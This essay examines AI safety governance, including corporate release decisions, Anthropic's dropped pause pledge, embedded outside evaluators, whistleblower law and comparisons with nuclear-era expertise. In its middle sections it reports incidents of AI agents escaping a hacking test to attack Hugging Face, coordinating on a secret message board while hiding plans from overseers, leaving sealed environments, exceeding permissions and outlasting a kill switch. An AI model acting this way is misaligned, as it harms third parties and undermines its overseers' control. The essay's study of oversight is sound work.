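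Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. The officer is Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders who own no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. The trustees can't block a particular release, though they could replace directors who allowed a bad one. Under the terms Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could rewrite the trust without the trustees' consent. That may matter more once the company has to satisfy outside investors. It was due to sell shares to the public on 19 November 2026, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

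Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer about who decides. In the February 2025 version, a model that reaches a warning level triggers a response plan, which "appropriate" company councils must approve. The framework gives examples of these councils, including one for the safety of very advanced AI, but does not name a person to settle disagreements between them.

OpenAI employees who think the company is breaking its own rules can report it through an internal hotline, and Anthropic's policy lets employees do so anonymously. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to run an anonymous channel for reports of catastrophic danger, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and show the reports to directors every quarter. The law lets safety staff bring their concerns to the directors, who can still decide to do nothing.

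OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 for not being consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days the board had agreed to take him back. A law firm's review later concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Still, the episode suggests that a board would need the support of a good part of the staff to stop a release that management wanted.

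### The end of the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised to give the team, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team needed computing power as Sandia's engineers needed a laboratory, because it could test many of its ideas only by training models. In the team's best-known paper, Collin Burns and his colleagues examined whether a weak model could usefully supervise a stronger one.

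Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised share of computing power and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it would continue the research in other teams.

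OpenAI's Superalignment team had good access to the company's models and a leader who had helped found the company. But its technical capacity depended on a promise that no outsider could check or enforce. When the arms control agency lost a third of its budget in 1973, the cut was visible in public records, whereas OpenAI has apparently never published how much the Superalignment team received.

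The resignations also drew attention to OpenAI's exit agreements. Vox reported that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from these terms. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival AI company, the same month.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped this promise in the third version of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

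Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder who became its Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, defended the change to Time. He argued that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while its rivals raced ahead. This is a serious argument, because a careful company that drops out leaves AI development to less careful ones. But a promise to pause only when the company is comfortably ahead will rarely require a sacrifice. People responsible for safety helped make the case for the new policy, so managers were not simply overruling their experts. It is unclear how many of the other safety staff agreed.

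The new policy relies more on regular Risk Reports. In these, Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is low, and it sometimes invites outsiders to check the argument. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced models, reviewed the February report's section on AI that speeds up AI research. METR (2026) judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it criticized a survey of how the models were used for its small sample and coarse questions. METR could publish this criticism but could not make Anthropic change anything.

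### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on its premises for a total of six days. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

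The investigators stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had not redacted anything else important to their conclusions. That is a valuable assurance about what they saw, but they did not see everything they needed. In July METR had described what a thorough investigation would require. According to The Decoder, its list included:

- running all the models involved and reproducing their behaviour in similar situations;
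- reading complete transcripts, or having the test environments in order to reconstruct events;
- interviewing staff;
- searching the training data for similar incidents.

For a still deeper inquiry, METR wanted to remove parts of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changed.

Critics of the investigation complained that the team could not use the model responsible for about 95 per cent of the activity. Because there were so many messages, the team also relied on AI to analyse them, including a model that had itself misbehaved. If the models had been conspiring, that model's analysis could not have been trusted. OpenAI let the investigators return twice when their first access proved inadequate, which was more than a company bent on concealment would have allowed, but it decided each time how much more access to give them.

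METR is also investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models left sealed test environments and got into other organisations' systems, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

A lawsuit may eventually uncover more than either investigation. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest these allegations, but California can ask a judge to order the release of documents, which METR cannot do.

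### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' account of the report, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. This is the clearest recent case of a leading company shelving a release because of its test results.

Safety work evidently affected the decision, since someone at OpenAI ran those tests and reported an unwelcome result. It is unclear who recommended holding the model back, whether Altman needed persuading, and whether Kolter's committee took part. If Altman already agreed with the recommendation, the decision is little evidence of whether he would follow safety advice he disagreed with.

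The circumstances also made caution easier. OpenAI's agents had attacked another firm two months earlier, so the company could expect regulators and customers to judge a second accident harshly. According to Mowshowitz, it had released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November. If OpenAI had fixed the fault by then, the tests worked as they should. Outsiders would need the test results for both versions to know whether it had.

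### METR moves into Anthropic

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to admitting them. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". The companies then negotiated with the evaluators over what the evaluators could publish, and Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over this because they feared their trade secrets would be exposed.

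Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, describes the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

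Few evaluators will get such good terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. An evaluator in the lowest tier studies a narrow question and needs the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, started in this tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the middle tier, an evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can challenge.

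A separate METR project, which began before Amodei's promise, gives the best indication of how redactions work in practice. Over about 11 weeks from mid-August, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The speed-up matters because a company whose models help build their successors may produce dangerous abilities faster than anyone can test for them. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

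Most of the METR staff involved thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They were far from certain, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives their range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

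Access to the private report still revealed something the public did not know. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". As Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the wording in the private version of the same report was less confident. It put the central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement was technically correct, but a reader could easily have imagined a much lower figure.

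METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) the same day. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic did not have to accept that judgment. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a company report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

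### How much evidence should evaluators publish?

McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that explaining what was speeding up Anthropic's research would be commercially sensitive and help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Faster progress at those companies would increase the risk that METR was worried about.

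Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had made the opposing case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writing for herself rather than METR. She argued that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, so evaluators should investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy methods that work, scientists with no stake in the industry could form their own views, and readers could judge how good the evaluator was. If evaluators publish only a verdict, a company can hire a friendly evaluator and few people will notice.

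Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of evidence. Describing how agents hid their plans from their overseers mostly helps people who want to prevent it, but describing which techniques doubled a company's research speed helps its competitors at least as much. This difference may be why the Hugging Face report needed few important redactions while the study of research speed needed many. It also means that outside checks will be weakest on how fast models are improving, the subject that worries Amodei most.

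### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a defined task.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
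| Goodfire | Examine what happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring, should follow |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests of models' behaviour after training | Six weeks on site, reporting to the company and the public |

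Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the most informative about the limits on evaluators' access. The team can see relevant code, training data and results, and can query unfinished versions of models, but only for agreed models, periods and claims. OpenAI may withhold material for security or technical reasons, or to protect its intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain these conditions in public.

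Interviews are more restricted. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest others. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They may publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week. If Apollo has access to the monitor's records, it can look for the gap there. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI to confirm the story, and if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report only the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

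Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She argued that employees "help you find your blind spots", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

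In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but thought the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. He is right, because someone restricted to approved colleagues and one project, with no access to internal messages, does not have "employee-like access" in any ordinary sense. Anthropic's terms for METR come much closer, though they also exclude model design.

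### Who chooses, pays and dismisses them

Both companies choose their own evaluators, which experts told Reuters threatened the evaluators' independence. Payment varies between evaluators. METR relies on donations and, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, takes no money for its risk assessments, although companies give it free use of their models. In August 2026 METR said it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so losing one company's favour would not bankrupt it, but it would lose access to that company's models, which donors cannot replace.

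Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting company, directly for its evaluation work, and that the two have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

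Goodfire, which works for OpenAI's researchers as much as for the public, raises a similar question. Mowshowitz thought its role looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Having refused, Goodfire is presumably not too eager to please OpenAI, but the possibility of a future sale could still influence what it writes about the company.

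A company hardly needs to dismiss an evaluator on a short contract. If Transluce writes an embarrassing report during its six weeks, OpenAI can choose a different evaluator for the next phase. Reactor inspectors also leave a plant after some years, but the regulator decides when to move them and sends their replacements.

### The case for voluntary arrangements

The companies can point out that voluntary arrangements start quickly. METR was working inside Anthropic about a month after Amodei's essay, whereas Congress took years to give reactor advisers a legal role. OpenAI is right that there are no settled standards, and a law that specified today's tests might force companies to keep running them after better ones existed. Confidential access may also encourage candour, as the nuclear industry has long argued about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' private inspections.

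Critics reply that a company can narrow an evaluator's task, redact its evidence or decline to renew its access just when the findings matter most. A regulator backed the nuclear institute, but no regulator in the United States has comparable authority over a new AI model. METR's November report partly supports both sides. Shortly before selling shares, Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion the company could not have welcomed, but it also removed most of the best evidence for that conclusion.

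None of the published terms gives an evaluator the right to stop a training run or a release. The most METR can do is write a critical report, whereas Robert Peurifoy could refuse to sign for a new nuclear weapon that lacked safety features.

### The accord and the states

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its terms include internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. OpenAI said its November assessments supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's more demanding promise, and worried that the accord was letting the company settle for less.

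States have gone further than the federal government. Illinois now has a law on auditing AI developers, and California has one on the auditors themselves. A company can't cancel a compulsory audit after a bad result. But if an auditor checks only whether a company follows its own framework, the company can pass by writing an undemanding one. Companies can easily rewrite their commitments, as Anthropic did in February.

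### Protection for whistleblowers

Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes or breaches of regulations, but training a dangerous AI model often breaks no law, so these laws give AI safety staff limited protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It bars large developers from punishing a safety employee for telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Employees who win a case can recover their lawyers' fees.

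The act mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming may have to rely on weaker general laws. The act also does not protect a person who goes straight to a newspaper. The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but a worker in California would usually have trouble using it. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect both employees and contractors under federal law.

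The California act probably does not cover embedded evaluators, because they work for METR or Apollo rather than for the developer. Their agreements may let them disclose a disputed redaction, but if they warned the attorney general and the company then ended their access, they could not claim to have lost a job there.

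## Can AI safety experts follow the nuclear path?

An outside evaluator whose access ends with a contract would be better placed with a security clearance, a government post and a law protecting it. Some nuclear experts obtained all three after 1945. The hope that AI safety experts can do the same rests on six premises:

1. The state controls the dangerous knowledge, so a clearance lets an expert in.
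2. Experts can measure the danger well enough for officials to set a standard.
3. The experts agree enough for officials to take their advice seriously.
4. A sudden accident or attack turns their warnings into official posts.
5. Someone powerful gains from listening to them.
6. The law protects their posts when politics changes.

No earlier community had all six advantages. Counter-terrorism experts gained posts without agreeing on what terrorism was, and Sandia's engineers spent fifteen years without a patron. So one false premise doesn't defeat the argument, though several might.

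### What scholars take from the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) systematically surveys 43 scholarly works that are mainly about AI risk or governance, engage properly with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. Hatz found them by searching two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language works that linked AI with terms such as "arms control", and then following up their references.

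In these works, historians of the 1940s find that a frightening new technology can briefly make radical proposals respectable, but that a plan that locks in one country's lead looks unfair to its rivals. Writers on international bodies often start from the International Atomic Energy Agency and conclude that nobody should simply copy it, because software is much harder to monitor than plutonium. Some would control advanced chips instead, because chips are physical objects that come from a few suppliers. Writers on domestic regulation are the most optimistic. Several want a single outside overseer, and some stress that it needs its own technical experts.

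Hatz criticises people who dismiss the comparison between AI and nuclear technology because the two differ. She argues that people can still draw useful concepts from it, learn what won't work and discuss a wider range of proposals. Those are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they don't show that AI experts can repeat it. She also concedes that history can't be rerun, and that which nuclear episode is most relevant may change faster than scholars can publish. Her rule for selecting works favours authors who already thought the nuclear case instructive. Few of the works seem to be about how experts gained authority. In one that comes close, Katja Grace studied Leo Szilard's efforts before the bomb existed and found that his success was limited or ambiguous.

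In February 2026, more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and think tanks discussed the same comparison in Washington. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), they found it informative but incomplete. Several objected to invoking the Manhattan Project, because the government is not the main builder of AI and can't manage the problem through central secrecy. Speakers also described a "translation problem" in which policymakers often don't understand the models well enough to write precise rules, and AI developers often don't understand how nuclear forces operate in a crisis.

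The participants took no vote, and much of the discussion was about using AI in nuclear forces. Still, many of them knew the nuclear precedent firsthand, and they doubted that anyone could build an AI equivalent of the non-proliferation system in one step. Jones (2025), in *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, accepts most of the differences but thinks they are a reason for nuclear experts to get involved. Nuclear experts have experience building norms between hostile governments, which few AI researchers have.

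### Who controls the knowledge?

Hardly anyone can become an expert in bomb design without a security clearance, whereas AI knowledge is mostly held outside government. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that companies built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, while governments built two. It adds that nuclear power has a fairly clear line between peaceful and military use, because a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium. By contrast, an AI model that helps one chemist design a drug might help another make a nerve agent, so a government can't classify only the dangerous part. Many models slightly behind the best are also free to download, so researchers without a clearance can study much of the danger.

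The American government took more control over AI in 2026. The NSA now measures AI models' hacking ability with classified tests. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, it gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). According to an article in Lawfare, a company might break export law by testing its own model for weapons knowledge, even in good faith and entirely inside the United States.

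The premise is true of weapons knowledge and the government's own tests, but not of most other AI safety work. An expert who wants to know whether an unreleased model deceives its developers needs the company's permission to study it, which a security clearance doesn't provide.

### Can anyone measure the danger?

The Pentagon's 1968 standard allowed a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in each accident, and international inspectors look for the loss of about eight kilograms of plutonium. Ankit Panda, a nuclear scholar who wrote a paper for the February meeting, thinks it is much harder to find such a figure for computing power, because data, training methods and design also affect how dangerous a model is. The European Union has set a figure for the amount of calculation that goes into a model, but this is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Participants at the meeting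 said that models are "spiky", very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others. A model that passes a test in one setting may fail in another.

Nuclear engineers could not calculate the risk for a whole bomb, so they relied on parts they could test. AI regulators could do something similar. For example, they could require a company to show that its kill switch works under a range of conditions, without first agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that an automated kill switch failed on 20 September, and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Evaluators can also count how often a model breaks into a simulated network.

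Measurement is therefore good enough to set some standards on hacking, weapons knowledge and containment, but not to set a limit on the chance that a capable model will deliberately escape control, the danger many AI safety experts worry about most.

### Do the experts agree?

Arms controllers in the 1960s changed American policy even though they belonged to rival factions. But when physicists disagreed about the hydrogen bomb in 1949, politicians who wanted the bomb could choose which physicists to believe.

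AI experts have a more basic disagreement, about whether a catastrophe is likely at all. Several authors in Hatz's review contrast this with the reaction to Hiroshima, after which nobody doubted what the weapon could do. Klyman and Piliero note that AI has not yet caused mass deaths. In a speech to the United Nations in September, President Trump dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax". That month the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly supported slowing down, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that companies already had strong reasons to move at a safe pace.

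There is more agreement about what to do. In November 2026 ten AI companies and six governments backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong (BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

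People can support such measures for different reasons. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent and another who puts it at 30 per cent can both want outsiders to test the most capable models, just as the reactor safety committee's members all approved the Fermi letter despite their disagreements. The experts agree enough to argue for testing and incident reports, but not enough to win an argument for stopping development, because officials who oppose a halt can easily find a respected scientist who opposes it too.

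### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Crises only sometimes increase experts' influence. Sputnik brought scientists into the White House, but the fire at Grand Forks did not lead to repairs of old bombs, and the attacks of September 2001 did not give Richard Clarke more authority. The AI incidents of 2026 allow a comparison between the United States and Australia, because OpenAI's agents got into government websites in both countries.

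The White House responded with the Super Intelligence Force and a voluntary accord that does not require companies to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

In June, an OpenAI agent entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. On 10 November, Australian ministers accepted the 18 recommendations of an official review and announced that they would write safety rules for frontier AI companies into law. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that companies would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator would enforce the rules, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise.

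Australia has no leading AI developer to protect, so it has less to lose from strict rules. Its government has also published no draft bill. But the comparison suggests that an accident makes officials act but doesn't determine whom they turn to. Panda warns that AI may never have its own "Hiroshima moment" and may instead spread through society gradually, as electricity did. Safety experts would then have to persuade governments after many smaller incidents, and officials could treat each one as a fault that the company had since fixed.

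### Who gains from listening?

In 1974, officials welcomed a team that could search for terrorists' bombs, but they did not welcome a letter about unsafe bombs in their own arsenal. AI experts face much the same preference for help against outside threats over warnings about the government's own programs.

In an interview after the Super Intelligence Force's first meeting in October, its leader, Jay Clayton, talked about espionage, cyber attacks and competition from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. He also said that the United States must lead responsibly, and that the force's study of AI risks would draw on Nobel laureates. Clayton would probably listen to an expert who could tell him how to keep hackers out of the power grid, but probably not to one who wanted him to stop an American company's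 training run.

The companies also have competing interests. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the Chinese financial journalist 李 (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private AI regulator. The order stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed new rules. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

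Bank supervisors may be more dependable patrons. PYMNTS reports that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against attacks that use AI. A supervisor has legal power over banks and would take much of the blame if AI were used to empty their accounts. AI experts have patrons for defensive work, but nobody in Washington with enough power has yet shown much interest in restraining AI.

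### How much would a statute protect?

Nixon could abolish his science advisory committee because no statute required it, whereas a statute has required the reactor safety committee since 1957, and it still exists. Statutes have protected individual advisers less well, since the Atomic Energy Commission was able to revoke Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954.

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's testing centre have no statutes of their own, though the European Union's scientific panel does and Australia's proposed regulator would. Most AI experts in government therefore lack the statutory basis that this premise assumes.

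Legislators could write a statute that sets out the right to access models, the duty to publish findings and the protection of the director's post, without specifying the tests. These provisions would not become outdated when a new model appears, as today's tests could.

### Would security clearances help?

The citizenship rule would keep many AI researchers in the United States from getting an ordinary clearance even if an agency wanted to sponsor them. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad.

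*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives similar figures from a sample of 675 researchers with papers at a leading conference in 2019. Among those at American institutions, 31 per cent had earned their first degrees in the United States and 27 per cent in China. India and Europe each accounted for 11 per cent. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did six years later.

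These figures suggest that a strict citizenship rule would exclude a large part of the field. They don't measure citizenship, though, and some of the researchers have presumably become American citizens. They also cover AI researchers in general, and the proportion among safety researchers could be different.

Security clearance is also slow. Most top secret cases averaged 172 days in 2019. At that pace, if an agency had sponsored an evaluator when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, she would have received her clearance around the end of September. By then Anthropic had produced Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Temporary access would help, but only if the agency chose to grant it.

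Political pressure is making it harder for foreigners to gain access. In January eleven senators urged the energy secretary to bar Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, which had admitted about 3,200 in the 2024 fiscal year, according to The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs* (2026). The senators argued that the Energy Department could not properly vet so many people. In October the authorities arrested a Saudi OpenAI engineer who had allegedly hidden a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. An advocacy group, Humans First, then warned about foreign nationals at AI companies (Mint's *AI national security threat*).

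The fear of espionage has some basis, since a court convicted a former Google engineer in January of stealing AI secrets to benefit China. But broad bans can do damage. The June export controls on Anthropic's models also cut off the company's own foreign employees, presumably including people whose job was to make the models safe.

Just Security proposes that companies match each employee's background check to the harm that employee could do. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of official watchlists. People who question unreleased models or test them for weapons knowledge would also face a review of their foreign contacts. The few who could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would face checks much like the government's own. A presidential memorandum in June told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence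 agencies to help willing companies protect their models, including by assisting with vetting.

This is more sensible than a ban, but it leaves two difficulties. California law can entitle job candidates to a copy of a background report, and counter-intelligence investigators won't want to reveal what they know to a suspected spy. The rules on military exports also set a policy of denying licences for Chinese citizens, so companies might have to keep some of their best researchers out of the tests that look for weapons knowledge.

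An expert who can get a clearance would benefit mainly by seeing the classified tests, including how the NSA chose its threshold, but she couldn't publish what she found. She might still argue from public evidence, as Garwin and Bethe did about missile defence. She could do this by reproducing a worrying result on a model that anyone can download, if such a model is capable enough.

Her sponsor might also be the agency she was criticising. A former employer could count against her too, as Anthropic apparently did against Collin Burns. Mondaq reports that the government had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit how officials used its models.

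On balance, clearances make sense for the fairly small group of people who test models for hacking and weapons knowledge, but little sense as the normal way into AI safety work. The cleared group would also need outside colleagues who could publish freely, because otherwise nobody could tell whether its tests were any good.

### Too close to the companies, and too focused on security

The same few people keep appearing as company employees, outside testers and government advisers. 李 names two possible science advisers to a standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, though the organisers had not approached everyone on their list. One is Beth Barnes, who founded METR. The other is Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI and the American AI Safety Institute, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board while advising the government's testing centre. Both are very well qualified,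 but an outsider could reasonably question whether the people checking the companies are independent of them.

Working closely with companies also carries a less obvious danger. In a study that Hatz reviews, Stafford and colleagues modelled competing AI developers and found that investment in safety can increase the overall risk, because it may encourage a developer to release an immature system sooner. If that is right, an expert who makes a model somewhat safer might also help the company sell it before it is safe enough.

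Excluding everyone who has worked for an AI company would be a mistake, because it would rule out most of the people who have tested a frontier model before release. Public declarations of interest, funding from outside the industry, and a waiting period between jobs would deal with much of the problem of conflicts of interest.

Amos Toh's complaint that the American testing centre's security focus pushes other harms aside applies to AI safety experts more widely. RUSI says the question of who may use the best models is quietly moving from open politics into national security. If a biased program rejects a woman for a job, she can explain what happened without a security clearance, but the AI safety institute may have no official whose job is to listen to her.

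Safety experts can answer that an agency with one job tends to do it better, and that nobody expects reactor inspectors to control electricity prices. This answer is fair as long as other agencies have the money and powers to deal with the other harms. Security measures can also cause such harms. Sheehan and Zhuang report that in a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent said they felt the American government had racially profiled them.

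### Four proposals

Reformers have suggested several ways to give outside experts a firmer position. They would provide quite different things:

| Proposal | Access | Voice | Technical capacity | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded research centres as assessors | Models that developers lend to the government | Advice before the NSA decides | Existing staff and secure buildings | None |
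| Published criteria for trusted partners | Early use of models for those who qualify | None | None | None |
| An industry self-regulatory organisation | Whatever its members agree to | Seats for outsiders, in one version | Possibly its own testers | Only over companies that submit to it |
| A statutory testing body | A legal right to evaluate models | Advice to a regulator | A government institute | Penalties, through the regulator |

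The first two come from Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director sets the standard for a dangerous model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. Liu wants the Pentagon to appoint assessors from federally funded research centres, such as Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

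The weakness is that the Pentagon, which the NSA belongs to, would choose and pay the people checking the NSA's work. The Pentagon can also easily drop advisers without explaining why, as it did with JASON in 2019. A two-week assessment would use up nearly half of the 30 days for which developers may lend a model. Even so, this is probably the easiest of the four to start, because the centres already have contracts and the President wouldn't need a new act of Congress.

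Liu's other proposal addresses favouritism. Companies that qualify as "trusted partners" get powerful models early and can use them to find flaws in their own systems, but the order doesn't define who qualifies. Liu would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A rejected electricity company could then check itself against the criteria and complain if officials had ignored them. This would do little for AI safety experts unless the criteria also covered organisations that test models. That small change in wording could matter a great deal to METR or the British institute.

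The industry's own plan is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. They planned to start the authority at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. A common standard would keep a careful company from losing time and customers to a careless one.

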